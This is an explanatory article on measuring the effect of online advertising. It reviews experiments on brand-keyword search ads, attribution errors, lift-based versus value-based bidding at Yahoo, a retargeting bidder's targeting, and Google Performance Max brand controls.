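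*Competition and Crowd-Out for Brand Keywords in Sponsored Search* (Simonov, Nosko and Rao, 2018) reports large experiments on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, with data from thousands of brands. When no rivals advertised, a brand's own ad raised clicks to its site by 1% to 4%, with smaller gains for larger brands. When rivals did advertise, they took 1% to 5% of the brand's clicks if its own ad appeared above theirs, and 18% to 42% if the brand had no ad.

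*Firms' Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices* (Rao and Simonov, 2018) gives averages from an earlier version of that work. Without rivals, the brand's ad raises the chance that a searcher clicks through to the brand by 1.4 percentage points, while counting clicks on the ad would suggest 40 points. When a rival is ready to take the top spot, removing the ad lowers that chance by about 15 points. If 40% of searchers click the ad in both cases, about one paid click in 29 is incremental without rivals, and about three in eight are with a rival. The standard bid of T × p would be the same in both cases.

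The estimate for undefended brands is the least secure, because companies that choose not to advertise on their own names may differ from those that do. Simonov and Hill (2018), in *Competitive Advertising on Brand Search*, avoided this problem by studying 1,459 brands in 2017 using a small share of searches on which Bing shuffles the ads at random for its own purposes. The shuffling sometimes moved a brand's ad out of the top spot even though the brand had bid enough to hold it. The paper's final version (2021) estimates that rivals take 6% to 15% of the traffic when the brand loses the top spot and 1% to 2% when it keeps it. Rivals still take a substantial share, but only about half as much as the earlier comparison suggested.

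Many of these clicks are also worth little to the rival. In the 2018 draft, 42.6% of people who clicked a rival's ad in the top spot returned to Bing within 30 seconds, compared with 6.2% of those who clicked the brand's own links. Simonov and Hill attribute 14.8 points of the 42.6% to the kind of people who click rivals' ads. The other 27.8 points are consistent with confusion, such as people assuming that the top link leads to the brand. People who come straight back can still click the brand's link, so the brand loses fewer customers than the number of clicks on rivals' ads would suggest.

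*The effects of search advertising on competitors* (Golden and Horton, 2021) reports another experiment, in which a company suspended its Google search ads in randomly selected US markets. The company lost customers, but only 63% as many as a non-experimental estimate had implied. According to a review of this literature, *Search Engine Revenue from Navigational and Brand Advertising* (Gleason, Koeninger and colleagues, 2024), the same study found that winning auctions on a competitor's name brought the winner no extra clicks. Rivals on the search page are a plausible explanation for Edmunds's losses, but they don't always take traffic.

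### The prisoner's dilemma

Google has let advertisers bid on other companies' trademarked names since 2004, so two competitors can end up paying for traffic that both used to get for free.

Suppose two equal firms each get 1,000 searches a month for their own names, and each visitor is worth $2. These numbers are invented, though close to the Bing estimates. Each firm can bid on both names or on neither. Bidding on its own name costs a firm $92, for 400 clicks at 23 cents each. Bidding on the other firm's name brings in 150 visitors if the other firm has no ad and 20 if it does, at 50 cents per visitor. The table gives one firm's monthly profit.

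| | Other firm stays out | Other firm bids |
|---|---|---|
| This firm stays out | $2,000 | $1,700 |
| This firm bids | $2,133 | $1,898 |

Each firm makes more by bidding, whatever the other does, so both bid and each makes $1,898. If neither bid, each would make $2,000. The search engine collects the combined difference of $204. The brand ads look justified to each firm, because it would lose $198 if it stopped while the other kept bidding. If either firm ran an incrementality test, it would correctly find a positive lift.

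A firm's incentive to bid on a rival's name depends on how much the visitors it takes are worth. If each were worth only $1, because many leave within seconds, bidding while the rival stays out would earn the firm $1,983, slightly less than if neither firm bid.

A brand also has an advantage in auctions for its own name, because search engines favor relevant ads. According to Gleason and colleagues, Simonov and Hill found that even the most relevant competitor would have to raise its bid seven- or eightfold to take the top spot from the brand. Clicks are therefore cheap for the brand, but it pays more than the listed price for each visitor it would otherwise have lost. Simonov and Hill cite a cost of $0.60 to $1.03 per incremental click for brands with rivals advertising below them, compared with a listed price of $0.23. Simonov, Nosko and Rao still find that defending the name is strongly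 profitable when rivals would otherwise take the top spot.

Search engines earn a lot from ads on searches for company names. Gleason and colleagues recorded the searches of 926 US residents in late 2020 and combined their ad clicks with price estimates from Google and Microsoft. Ads on searches that included a company's name, whether bought by that company or its rivals, produced an estimated 28% to 36% of Google's search revenue, or roughly $50 billion a year.

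A company may not be able to stop its ads safely even if no competitors are advertising on searches for its name. Rao and Simonov find that competitors are on average 8.4 percentage points more likely to advertise on a brand's name when the brand does not. For most brands the change is small, but for about one in twelve it exceeds 50 points. Competitors tend to appear right after the brand stops, which Rao and Simonov think is consistent with bidding software that reacts to the presence of other bidders.

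### What firms did after eBay's result became public

The news from eBay in March 2013 gave other companies a reason to check their own brand ads. Rao and Simonov used Bing's records from October 2011 to May 2015 to study how they reacted. They compared 395 firms that, like eBay, seldom faced a rival's ad in searches for their own name with 145 that nearly always did. The eBay result had little relevance to the second group, so that group's advertising indicates what the first would have done without the news.

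After the news, brand advertising by firms without rivals fell by about 11% relative to firms with rivals. Nearly all of the change came from firms running no brand ads at all, rather than from firms advertising a little less. Before the news, brand advertising was becoming more common in both groups. Afterwards, it kept spreading among firms with rivals but leveled off among firms without them. So the 11% includes firms that would have started buying brand ads but didn't, as well as firms that quit.

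Firms did not start running more tests either. Rao and Simonov looked for weeks in which a firm's brand advertising rose or fell by more than 50 percentage points, as eBay's did when it paused its ads. Such jumps occurred in about 2% of weeks, with no detectable change after the news. Yet about 72% of the 395 firms had at least one such jump during the period, whether from a test, an exhausted budget or a change of staff, so most already had the data they needed to estimate what their ads did. Rao and Simonov made these estimates themselves and found that firms whose ads had almost no effect were just as likely to be advertising in the final months of the data as firms whose ads worked.

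One possible reason is that brand clicks improve the figures companies use to judge their marketing managers. Rao and Simonov give an example in which a brand click costs 6 cents and any other search click costs 80 cents. If a fifth of the searches where the company advertises are for its own name, the average cost per click falls to 32 cents, because people click brand ads so often. A manager who reports only the average appears to pay less than half the usual price for traffic. An experiment could show that past spending was wasteful and lead to a smaller budget, so the manager has little reason to run one.

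There are more innocent explanations. Firms were less likely to react to the news if rivals tended to appear when they stopped advertising, which is sensible. The sums may also have been too small to bother with. The median brand in the data had about 576,000 searches on Bing over three and a half years, and people clicked its ad in roughly 29% of them. At 6 to 23 cents a click, that comes to about $3,000 to $11,000 a year. Google would have cost more, but few companies had tens of millions of dollars at stake, as eBay did.

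Sellers of ads kept publishing flattering figures. Search Engine Watch's *Brand Terms* (2014) presented a study by Bing's advertising business 18 months after the eBay news. In that study, brands got 88 clicks per 100 searches with an ad above their free link, compared with 56 with the free link alone. This gap of 32 clicks is at least 16 times the average effect of 1.4 to 2 points that randomized trials found on the same search engine. Competition from rivals can't explain the whole gap, since even the 15-point loss for brands targeted by rivals is less than half as large.

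A flattering measure can evidently stay in use for at least two years after a famous company has publicly discredited it, even when no learning system is involved. Some large advertisers still don't know what their brand ads do. According to ContentGrip's *Is branded search worth it?*, the audio company Bose has paused its own to find out.

### Sales that ads cause but get no credit for

Ads can also increase unpaid demand. Ju, Zhao and Aral (2025), in *Advertising Spillovers in Mobile Apps*, studied an American mobile game maker that stopped nearly all its advertising worldwide for about three weeks. Their data covered six games, each on Apple and Android devices, over 500 days in 2018 and 2019. Last-touch attribution classed new installs as paid if they followed a click on an ad, and as organic otherwise.

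Organic installs fell by about 27% when the ads stopped. If the ads had reached only people who would have installed the games anyway, organic installs should have risen, as eBay's free clicks did. Ju and colleagues think the reason for the fall is the app stores' charts, which rank apps largely by how many people have recently installed them. Paid installs push a game up the chart, where more people notice it and install it without clicking an ad. During the shutoff, the games' chart positions worsened by a factor of 2.3 to 3.3, so a game in 20th place would drop to between 46th and 66th.

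Longer-term data weakly support this explanation. Each $100 of ad spending was associated with 32.3 paid installs and 2.2 organic installs on the same day. The link between spending and organic installs disappeared when Ju and colleagues controlled for chart position, as expected if ads increase organic installs by raising an app's chart position. But the organic estimate had a standard error of 3.0, so it was not clearly different from zero even before they added that control.

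The 27% is also less certain than a result from a randomized test. The company stopped advertising everywhere at once, so there was no comparison group, and anything else that changed in those weeks could have affected installs. It had also moved spending forward into the weeks before the shutoff, which makes the drop look bigger than if spending had gone from its normal level to zero. The per-dollar figures suggest a smaller effect. Organic installs made up just over 40% of the total, or roughly 21 for every 32 paid ones, so losing 2.2 of them would be a fall of about 10%. It is believable that organic installs fell because the ads stopped, since the fall coincided with a sharp drop in the charts, but the effect could easily be half the size the shutoff suggests.

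This kind of spillover also makes incrementality tests understate what the ads did. Installs by people who see the ads raise the game's position in the chart, and some people in the comparison group install it after seeing the same chart. Ju and colleagues argue that advertisers need market-wide shutoffs to detect the effect, but a global shutoff gives up the randomized comparison.

Ads also miss out on credit when the purchase happens somewhere the advertiser's tracking can't reach. Konitzer (2026), in *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal*, models people who discover a product through an ad on a social network and then buy it from a marketplace they trust more. Let t be the share of ad-caused sales that people complete elsewhere, and f the share of those that tracking matches back to the ad. The ad gets credit for the 1 − t completed on the network and for the matched part of the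 rest, f × t. Adding the two gives

credited return = true return × (1 − t(1 − f))

If the ads bring in 1,000 new buyers and 30% of them buy through a marketplace, tracking may miss those 300 sales. If it misses them all, the ads get credit for 700 sales, and the marketplace may credit the other 300 to its own ads.

The effect on the budget can be larger than the error in the count. Konitzer assumes that sales grow with spending s as s^β, where β is below 1 because each extra dollar brings in fewer buyers. An advertiser that keeps spending until the credited return on the last dollar reaches a fixed floor will then spend

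(1 − t(1 − f))^(1/(1 − β))

times the right amount. With β = 0.5 and the 30% loss above, that is 0.7 squared, or 49%. Missing 30% of the sales leads the advertiser to cut its spending by half.

Konitzer works at GrowthLoop, which sells the kind of experiment-based measurement the paper recommends. The paper has no data on how large t and f are in practice. Its model also leaves out the baseline, so every sale credited to the ad counts as one the ad caused. If the baseline is included, and people who would have bought anyway are as likely to buy elsewhere as people the ad persuaded, the credited rate is (1 − t(1 − f)) × (a + b), where a is the baseline rate and b is the ad's true effect.

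The two errors then have opposite effects on the ad's credit. In the earlier invented example, 1% of strangers bought after clicking, and 0.8 percentage points of that was lift. If tracking misses 30% of sales, the ad gets credit for 0.7%, slightly less than the lift. For past site visitors, it gets credit for 2.8%, still far more than the lift of 1 point. An auto-bidder that learns from these counts would bid too little for the strangers and too much for the past visitors.

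Brand searches can result from other ads. Konitzer gives the example of a driver who repeatedly passes a billboard, eventually searches for the product and buys it after clicking a search ad. The search ad gets the credit, although the billboard created the demand. The same could happen inside an automated campaign that buys both video ads and ads on brand searches, as Google's Performance Max can. If a video leads someone to search for the company by name, the sale might still happen without the search ad, but it would be lost without the whole campaign. A high share of brand searches in a campaign therefore does not by itself prove waste, even when the brand-search ads add few sales of their own.

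## Field tests of bidders paid per credited purchase

Some advertisers hire a firm to bid for them and pay it a fixed fee for each credited sale. The firm, called a demand-side platform, buys the ad space with its own money and keeps what is left of the fees. In *Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection*, Xu, Shao and colleagues (2016) showed that a firm paid this way can lose money by bringing the advertiser more buyers. They then compared two auto-bidders in live campaigns at Yahoo, where most of the team worked.

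### Two users and a $100 fee

In their example, the fee (the CPA) is $100, and the firm can bid to show an ad to either of two users. User A has a 4% chance of buying if she sees the ad and a 3% chance if she doesn't. User B has a 2% chance of buying with the ad and a 0.1% chance without it. The highest rival bid for each user is $3.50.

The usual bidder makes the standard bid, T × p, where T is the fee. Xu and colleagues call this value-based bidding. This bidder offers $4 for A and $2 for B, so it wins A and loses B. Under their alternative, lift-based bidding, the bidder offers a fixed amount times the lift, which is 1 percentage point for A and 1.9 points for B. If the fixed amount is $200, it offers $2 for A and $3.80 for B, so it wins B instead.

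| | Value-based bidder wins A | Lift-based bidder wins B |
|---|---|---|
| Total expected sales | 0.041 | 0.050 |
| Credited sales | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| Incremental sales | 0.010 | 0.019 |
| Fees from the advertiser | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| Cost of ad space | $3.50 | $3.50 |
| Bidding firm's profit | $0.50 | −$1.50 |

With lift-based bidding, the advertiser gets more sales and pays half as much in fees. The bidding firm gets credit for half as many sales but spends the same on ad space, so it goes from making a profit to losing money.

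If each sale earns the advertiser $200 before advertising costs, a figure the example doesn't specify, the ad for A brings in $2 of extra gross profit and uses $3.50 of ad space, so the advertiser and the bidding firm together lose $1.50. The firm makes money on this ad only because the advertiser loses $2. The ad for B gains them 30 cents together, but the advertiser gains $1.80 and the firm loses $1.50.

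### Why the example generalizes

Xu and colleagues prove that the result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Imagine two firms bidding for the same advertiser in second-price auctions, with no other bidders. One offers T × p and the other offers k × lift, where k is the price it puts on an incremental sale. The lift-based firm wins a user whenever

lift / p > T / k

The left side is the share of that user's purchases that the ad causes, which is 25% for user A and 95% for user B. The cutoff is 50% when T is $100 and k is $200. The lift-based firm wins users above the cutoff, and the value-based firm wins those below it. If k gives both firms the same number of credited sales, more of the lift-based firm's sales are incremental, so the advertiser gets more sales in total.

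They also prove that the lift-based firm pays more for ad space per credited sale. In a second-price auction between two firms, the winner pays the other's bid. The lift-based firm pays T × p for every user it wins, which is exactly T per credited sale. Its fee is also T, so it makes no profit. The value-based firm pays less than T × p per user, so it does make a profit. This proof depends heavily on there being only two bidders. In a real auction, other advertisers with different customers usually set the price, so theory alone can't determine how much more the lift-based firm would pay.

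### Paying for the share of a sale that the ad caused

According to Xu and colleagues, a rational bidding firm will always offer

bid = CPA × p × probability of getting credit if the sale happens

When a single firm handles all of an advertiser's ads, the last factor is close to 1 and the formula reduces to the standard bid. When several firms compete for credit under last-touch attribution, a firm can raise this factor by showing its ad as late as possible before the purchase. *The Implications of Advertising Personalization for Firms, Consumers, and Ad Platforms* (Frick, 2018) also describes this incentive. The baseline still raises the bid whether one firm or several handle the ads.

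Xu and colleagues propose to fix this by changing how much credit the firm gets. If the advertiser credits it with only lift/p of each sale, p cancels out and the rational bid becomes CPA × lift. A firm that knows it will get a quarter of the credit for a sale to A and 95% for a sale to B has no reason to prefer A.

But the advertiser would have to raise the fee. At $100 per full credit, the firm would offer $1 for A and $1.90 for B and lose both auctions. At $190, it would offer $3.61 for B, win, and expect to make 11 cents. The advertiser would pay $3.61 for extra sales worth $3.80. Both would gain compared with not advertising, but the firm made 50 cents under the old contract, so it has little reason to suggest the new one.

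The new contract also requires someone to estimate lift/p for each buyer. If the bidding firm makes the estimate, it has an incentive to overestimate.

### How Yahoo's bidder estimated lift

Xu and colleagues trained one model to predict whether a user would convert within a set period, between several hours and several days, after a random moment in the user's history. The model's inputs were the user's earlier ad views, clicks, searches, page visits and app use, along with age group, gender and region. To estimate the lift from an ad, the researchers ran the model on the user's actual history and on the same history with an extra view of the ad, then took the difference between the two predictions.

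Most conversion models learn only from people who saw or clicked an ad. Xu and colleagues sampled all users instead, because most conversions, usually more than 90%, came from people to whom Yahoo had not shown the advertiser's ads.

However, the ad views in the histories were not random, because earlier bidders had bought ads mainly for likely buyers. A history with more ad views may therefore predict a purchase even if the ads did nothing, and the model could count this as lift. Such errors would make the lift-based bidder less effective, but they wouldn't bias the live test, which compared actual conversions in randomly chosen groups.

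The researchers set k at the CPA times the average p, divided by the average lift. In the two-user example, this gives about $207, close to the $200 used there. The lift-based bidder then bids as much on average as the value-based one, and the two differ only in which users they bid more for. A bidder that instead multiplied the ordinary CPA by lift would seldom win an auction against value-based rivals.

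### The live test

The researchers split users at random into three equal groups. Yahoo's system placed no bids for one group, used value-based bidding for another and used lift-based bidding for the third. They picked five advertisers, divided each one's budget equally between the two active bidders and ran the ads for a week. They counted every conversion in each group over the three weeks from the campaign's start. Both bidders spent their whole budget, and because the advertisers paid per credited sale, both were credited with the same number of sales.

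| Advertiser | Conversions without ads | Credited to each bidder | Incremental, value-based | Incremental, lift-based | Extra cost of ad space for lift-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 642 | 50 | 72 | 184 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 823 | 80 | 73 | 157 | 37.8% |
| 3 | 1,438 | 240 | 39 | 71 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 1,892 | 200 | 124 | 579 | 3.1% |
| 5 | 5,610 | 500 | 1,098 | 2,681 | 21.8% |

An advertiser looking only at credited sales would have seen no difference between the two bidders, but the lift-based bidder brought in 1.8 to 4.7 times as many incremental conversions. Based on its own accounts, Yahoo would have preferred the value-based bidder, which earned the same fees with cheaper ad space.

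The lift-based bidder cost more because it showed 4% to 46% more ads. Each ad cost 2.6% to 16.5% less, since every value-based bidder bids high for users who are likely to buy, and the lift-based bidder often let the others win them. *Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System* (2020) reported a similar result from a later test, in which the lift-based bidder showed 28% more ads per user with bids about a tenth as high.

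The lift-based bidder produced 1.6 to 4.5 times as many incremental conversions per dollar of ad space as the value-based bidder, so the additional ads don't explain the additional conversions.

It would also have been cheap to compensate Yahoo. The extra spending on ad space came to 19 cents per additional conversion for advertiser 1 and $9.85 for advertiser 3, with the others in between. By comparison, the value-based bidder spent $5.57 on ad space per credited sale for advertiser 1 and $106 for advertiser 3. The obstacle was that the contract paid only for credited sales. *A Real-World Implementation of Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System* (2022) also names bidding firms' lower profits as a reason the industry had been slow to adopt lift-based bidding, and reports a version that was more profitable for both sides under existing billing rules.

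### How much of the difference is noise

Xu and colleagues don't give error margins, but one can estimate them roughly from the conversion counts. If conversions are independent, the standard error of the difference between two groups is the square root of their combined count. For advertiser 1, the lift-based group had 826 conversions and the value-based group had 714, a difference of 112, with a standard error of about 39.

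| Advertiser | Lift-based minus value-based | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 39 |
| 2 | 84 | 43 |
| 3 | 32 | 55 |
| 4 | 455 | 67 |
| 5 | 1,583 | 122 |

Advertiser 3's difference is well within noise, and neither bidder's ads had a detectable effect for that advertiser compared with no ads. Advertiser 2's difference is borderline. The true margins of error are probably wider than these, because one person can convert several times and such conversions are not independent. If the standard errors were twice as large, the difference would still be very clear for advertisers 4 and 5, but not clear for the other three. All five differences favor the lift-based bidder, which would happen about one time in 32 if the two bidders were equally good.

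The effects are surprisingly large for display ads. With the lift-based bidder, advertiser 5 had 48% more conversions than without ads, whereas eBay's non-brand search ads raised sales by an estimated 0.66%. The difference may be partly because a conversion in the Yahoo test is any action the advertiser chose to record. Some could be sign-ups or other small steps, which an ad can prompt more easily than a purchase.

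Xu and colleagues also chose the five advertisers themselves and don't say how. The test is therefore good evidence that lift-based bidding can do much better, but weak evidence of how much better it would do for a typical advertiser.

### When credited sales were too low

Given eBay's experience, one would expect the value-based bidder to get credit for more sales than it caused. This clearly happened with advertiser 3, where the bidder got credit for 240 conversions and caused an estimated 39. Even the top of that estimate's rough 95% range is about 145.

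For two of the other advertisers, though, the value-based bidder was estimated to have caused more conversions than it got credit for. It got credit for 50 of advertiser 1's conversions and caused an estimated 72. For advertiser 5, the figures were 500 and 1,098. Advertiser 1's gap could easily be noise, since the estimate ranges from about 0 to 144. The range for advertiser 5 is roughly 880 to 1,316, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

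The two counts are not directly comparable. For the incremental figure, the researchers counted every conversion on the advertiser's website or app over three weeks, two of them after the ads had stopped. They included conversions by people who never saw an ad, then subtracted the total for the group without ads. The credited figure includes only conversions that the advertiser assigned to Yahoo, and the budget fixed that figure in advance. Some people the ads persuaded may have clicked another company's ad before converting, in which case last-touch attribution would have credited that company.

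Advertiser 5 paid for 500 conversions and got about 1,100 more conversions than it would have had without the ads, though this doesn't mean that attribution overlooked 598 particular sales. Cutting this campaign's budget on the assumption that credited sales are always inflated would have been a mistake.

### Whom a commercial bidder favored

The Yahoo researchers built both of the bidders they compared, but Frick, Belo and Telang (2023), in *Incentive Misalignments in Programmatic Advertising*, studied an ad platform's existing bidder. They wanted to know which people it favored and whether ads worked better on those people. Their randomized experiment covered 208,538 people in a retargeting campaign, which shows ads to people who have already visited the advertiser's site. Frick's thesis gives detailed figures for an earlier version with 20,918 people over seven weeks.

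The advertiser in the thesis was a large European online retailer. Anyone who had looked at a product category on its site entered the experiment, with an 80% chance of seeing the retailer's ads on other sites and a 20% chance of seeing ads for a charity instead. The retailer gave the platform a CPA goal, and the platform decided how much to bid for each ad view.

Advertisers can show charity ads to the comparison group to identify the people in it whom the platform would have reached. But this can invalidate an experiment if the platform optimizes the two kinds of ads separately, because it will then show them to likely shoppers in one group and likely donors in the other. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2016) developed an alternative called ghost ads, which works on platforms that optimize delivery. The platform records when it would have shown the ad to someone in the comparison group,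 so the advertiser doesn't need to buy charity ads.

Frick instead had the platform optimize both kinds of ads as one campaign, then checked whether the groups matched. The average bid was 1.1 euro cents in both groups. People in both saw about 20 ads each, and had visited the retailer's site an average of 1.37 and 1.34 times before their first ad. The 80/20 split also held at every bid level. The platform is therefore unlikely to have selected different kinds of people for the two groups.

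On average, the ads raised the odds of a purchase by about 19%, with a 95% range from 2% to 40%. Since about 5% of all the people in the experiment bought something, the ads raised the purchase rate from roughly 4.7% to 5.5%. About 15% of purchases by people who saw the ads were therefore incremental. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Ad platforms can target likely buyers without creating the most extra sales* that the published experiment also found a positive average effect on both purchases and return visits to the site.

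The ads were also very cheap. Twenty views at about a third of a cent each cost the retailer 7 cents per person. The average order was about €257, so an extra 0.8 purchases per hundred people would bring in about €2 of revenue per person. By this rough calculation, the retailer needed a profit margin of only 3% or 4% to break even. If the true effect were at the bottom of the range, the ads would probably have lost money. But the central estimate suggests the campaign was profitable, and it could have been more so if the platform had chosen its audience better.

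To find out whom the platform favored, Frick used the bids themselves, in a regression of roughly this form:

log-odds of purchase = constant + 14.5 × bid + 0.17 × ad + 0.5 × bid × ad

The odds are the probability of buying divided by the probability of not buying. Bid is the average amount in euros that the platform offered to reach the person, and ad is 1 for people who saw the retailer's ads and 0 for people who saw the charity's.

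The coefficient of 14.5 is for people who saw only charity ads. Among them, a bid one standard deviation (1.6 cents) above average was associated with 26% higher odds of buying from the retailer. The retailer's ads in this campaign can't have caused that difference, because these people never saw them. The platform was bidding more for people who were already more likely to buy.

Frick also used browsing and other data to predict each person's probability of buying. Bids were 1.3 cents higher for each additional 10 percentage points of predicted probability, an increase larger than the average bid itself, but the prediction explained only 7% of the variation in bids.

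Among the 1,113 people who bought something, the platform didn't bid more for those who placed larger orders. It even bid slightly less for people who browsed expensive products, about 8% below the average bid for each additional €1,000 in price. A CPA goal gives the bidder the same credit for selling a cable as for selling a television, and people looking at expensive products are less likely to buy on any given visit.

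These results fit both a platform pursuing its own income and software carrying out the retailer's instruction. The thesis models the platform's income as a fee per purchase, as in the Yahoo contract. But in the cost data, the retailer paid the auction price for each ad view, and the CPA was a goal.

### Did the ads work better on likely buyers?

A preference for likely buyers can still suit the advertiser, because someone comparing two shops may be both close to buying and easy to sway. Frick and colleagues show in a theoretical model that the platform and the advertiser agree on whom to target if ads have more effect on people who were already likely to buy. If ads have more effect on people who were unlikely to buy, the platform targets people the advertiser doesn't want.

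Bids can still be wrong when both sides agree on the ranking. Suppose an ad raises one person's probability of buying from 2% to 2.4% and another's from 10% to 10.5%. Both sides would rather reach the second person, who responds slightly more. But a bid of T × p would be more than four times as high for that person, even though the lift is only 25% larger. The standard bid is right only if lift grows in proportion to p.

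The last term of the regression tests whether ads worked better on people who received higher bids. Its coefficient is 0.5 with a standard error of 3.5, so Frick found no evidence of this. He concluded that the retailer was paying more for ads without getting more in return.

This conclusion is less certain than the finding about whom the platform favored, because the estimate is very imprecise. For people whose bids were one standard deviation above average, the ads' effect on the log-odds could plausibly have been between 40% and 170% of the average effect.

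The scale is also a problem, because a coefficient of zero would mean that the ads raised everyone's odds of buying by the same percentage, not that they added the same number of sales per person. If the ads raise the odds by 19%, a 2% chance of buying becomes 2.4%, and a 10% chance becomes 11.7%. The likely buyer's lift is 1.7 points, more than four times the other person's 0.4. If the coefficient were zero, lift would therefore be nearly proportional to p, the standard bid would rank people almost correctly, and the retailer could fix most of the overpayment by lowering its CPA goal.

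Frick also plotted the ads' effect in percentage points for ten groups of people, ordered from lowest bids to highest, and saw no upward trend. Percentage points are the right scale, but each group contained only about 420 people who saw the charity ads. The standard error in each group would be around 1.2 points, larger than the average effect of 0.8 points, so noise could easily obscure a trend.

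The prices the retailer paid are better evidence for Frick's conclusion. People whose ads cost twice the average had only about 19% higher odds of buying. Even if lift was proportional to the likelihood of buying, the retailer was paying double for roughly a fifth more lift. Much of the variation in price must have come from something other than the likelihood of buying, such as competition for the ad space.

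The published paper covers ten times as many people, so its sampling errors would be about a third as large if the design is similar. Frick and colleagues again found that the platform targeted likely buyers, and they found no evidence that ads worked better on people who were already more likely to buy. Their welfare analysis suggests that the platform's optimization reduced the retailer's profit and left the retailer and platform worse off overall.

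Everyone in a retargeting campaign has already visited the advertiser's site, so neither version shows what would have happened if the advertiser had spent the money on people who hadn't. The American Marketing Association's *Ad Retargeting Is Overrated* describes a test that made this comparison for a mattress company, with more than $5.7 million of ads on Google and Facebook. Ads to new audiences consistently did better than retargeting, although the platforms' own reports indicated the opposite. The researchers' explanation is that people often take about two weeks to choose a mattress after clicking an initial ad. During that time they see dozens of retargeting ads, and the last one they click gets the credit.

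### Limiting whom the platform can target

An advertiser can respond to inflated credit by offering a lower CPA. If the ads cause 15% of credited sales, it can offer 15% of what a sale is worth. Frick points out that the advertiser needs an experiment to know this percentage, that the percentage changes over time, and that the platform will favor likely buyers at any CPA.

Frick and colleagues propose that the advertiser instead restrict the platform to people who are profitable to target. To identify them, the advertiser estimates how likely each person is to buy without ads and how much ads would increase that likelihood. It needs both estimates because the ad's value depends on the increase, while purchases that would have happened anyway add to what the platform charges.

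The two users from the Yahoo example show how this could work. If a sale earns the advertiser $200 and the platform charges a CPA of $100, the ad for user A is worth $2 but has an expected cost of $4. The ad for user B is worth $3.80 and has an expected cost of $2. The advertiser should therefore exclude A and allow B.

Excluding A saves money, but the platform still bids only $2 for B and loses to the rival's $3.50. To win B, the advertiser also has to raise the CPA, which it can now do without overpaying for A. At a CPA of $180, the platform bids $3.60 for B, wins, and makes 10 cents. The advertiser pays $3.60 for extra sales worth $3.80. Together, the exclusion list and the higher CPA achieve what lift-based bidding would, without the platform changing its software.

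Frick and colleagues' proposal is difficult to apply because it depends on estimates of how ads affect individual people. The thesis data were too noisy to show how the ads' effect varied even among groups of 2,000, and an advertiser with less data than this retailer would be largely guessing. Nordqvist cautions that the results come from one campaign under one payment arrangement, and that the proposed restrictions may not help a different business.

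## Google's Performance Max and searches for the advertiser's own name

Frick and colleagues recommend restricting whom a platform can target, which is harder in Google's Performance Max because the software chooses the audience. A Performance Max campaign can show ads on Google Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and other sites. According to Google's *About Performance Max campaigns*, the advertiser sets a budget and a conversion goal and supplies text and pictures. Google's software then picks the searches, people and placements, and sets the bid in each auction. It can also write headlines and make videos.

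Advertisers can choose only from the four Smart Bidding goals described earlier, according to PPC Land's *Performance Max*, and none of these goals separates sales the ads caused from sales that would have happened anyway.

Advertisers can suggest search topics and types of customer, but Google treats these as hints. They can set firmer limits with negative keywords, which keep ads off particular queries, and brand exclusions, which keep ads off searches for a named brand. Since March 2026 they can also exclude lists of their own customers, according to Osmundson in *Google Adds New Performance Max Controls And Reporting Features*.

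AI Max is a set of Google features that brings similar automation to ordinary Search campaigns, where advertisers have traditionally picked the keywords themselves. The features match ads to searches beyond the keyword list, rewrite the ad text and choose which page of the advertiser's site people land on. Advertisers can exclude brands here too, but Google warns that turning AI Max off also turns off those exclusions. According to Search Engine Roundtable, Google will start automatically moving campaigns to AI Max in February 2027 if they use Dynamic Search Ads, an older tool that matches searches to a website's content.

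### Which campaign gets a brand search

Suppose a shop called Larkin Shoes runs a Search campaign on its own name alongside a Performance Max campaign. The two don't bid against each other. Google picks one of them to enter the auction, in this order:

1. An exact-match keyword identical to the query wins. Misspellings count as identical, but plurals and synonyms don't.
2. Next comes any other keyword, or a Performance Max search theme, that is identical to the query.
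3. If nothing is identical, Google's software narrows the Search campaign's keywords to the most relevant groups.
4. Among the ads that remain, the one with the highest Ad Rank wins. Ad Rank is a score that depends partly on the bid and partly on the quality of the ad.

If the shop has the exact keyword "larkin shoes", its Search campaign normally gets that query. But "larkin shoes sale" isn't identical to the keyword, so Performance Max can win it on Ad Rank. An auto-bidder that predicts a sale from this query will bid high. The Search campaign is likely to lose if the shop has kept that campaign's bids low because it doubts that brand ads add many sales.

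Performance Max can show an ad even when someone searches for the exact name, for example when the Search campaign is short of budget or targets a smaller area. This order of priority doesn't apply to Shopping ads, which show a product's picture and price, so one may appear next to the Search campaign's text ad. Google also doesn't treat queries in AI Mode or AI Overviews, its AI-generated search results, as identical to a keyword. As more people search this way, exact keywords will do less to keep brand searches out of Performance Max.

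Brand exclusions are more thorough because they also cover common misspellings and related brands. Google's *Search targeting & controls for Performance Max* recommends them to advertisers who want to "avoid paying for clicks from users who are already navigating to your site". Google accepts, then, that some of these clicks may not be worth buying. But an exclusion saves little if the advertiser's own Search campaign then buys the same clicks.

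According to Google's *Apply brand exclusions to Performance Max or Search campaigns*, brand exclusions in Performance Max apply to Search, Shopping and YouTube search, though the advertiser can exempt Shopping ads. The exclusions don't stop the campaign from showing banner or video ads to people who recently visited the advertiser's site.

### Goals limited to new customers

An advertiser can also set the software to favor new customers, and Google offers two ways to do this. With one, the software doesn't bid on existing customers. The other, which Google recommends for most advertisers, adds a bonus to the value of a customer's first purchase, so the software bids more for people it classifies as new.

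The bonus also appears in the reported conversion value. If an advertiser sets a $50 bonus and spends $25 on ads, a new customer's $100 purchase gives a reported ROAS of 6, although the credited revenue is only four times the ad cost.

Google recognizes existing customers from purchases it has tracked over as many as 540 days, and from lists or tags that the advertiser supplies. It can miss a customer who has switched phones. If several sales follow a single ad click, Google counts them all toward the bidding goal, even if some come from existing customers.

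A more basic problem is that a new customer might have bought without an ad. Someone who has filled a cart but never bought anything counts as new, and so does someone who heard about the shop from a friend and searched for it by name. The eBay tests found that ads worked best on people who had never bought from the site, so the new-customer goal probably helps on average, but it doesn't exclude sales that would have happened anyway.

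### Why brand searches look like a bargain

Google says Performance Max bids "based on your conversion probability". This probability, the p in the standard bid, is high for brand searchers and past visitors whether or not the ad changes what they do. For ads on other websites, Google also considers how many pages a person viewed on the advertiser's site and how close they came to buying. Brand searchers and past visitors are therefore likely to attract high bids on every channel the campaign uses.

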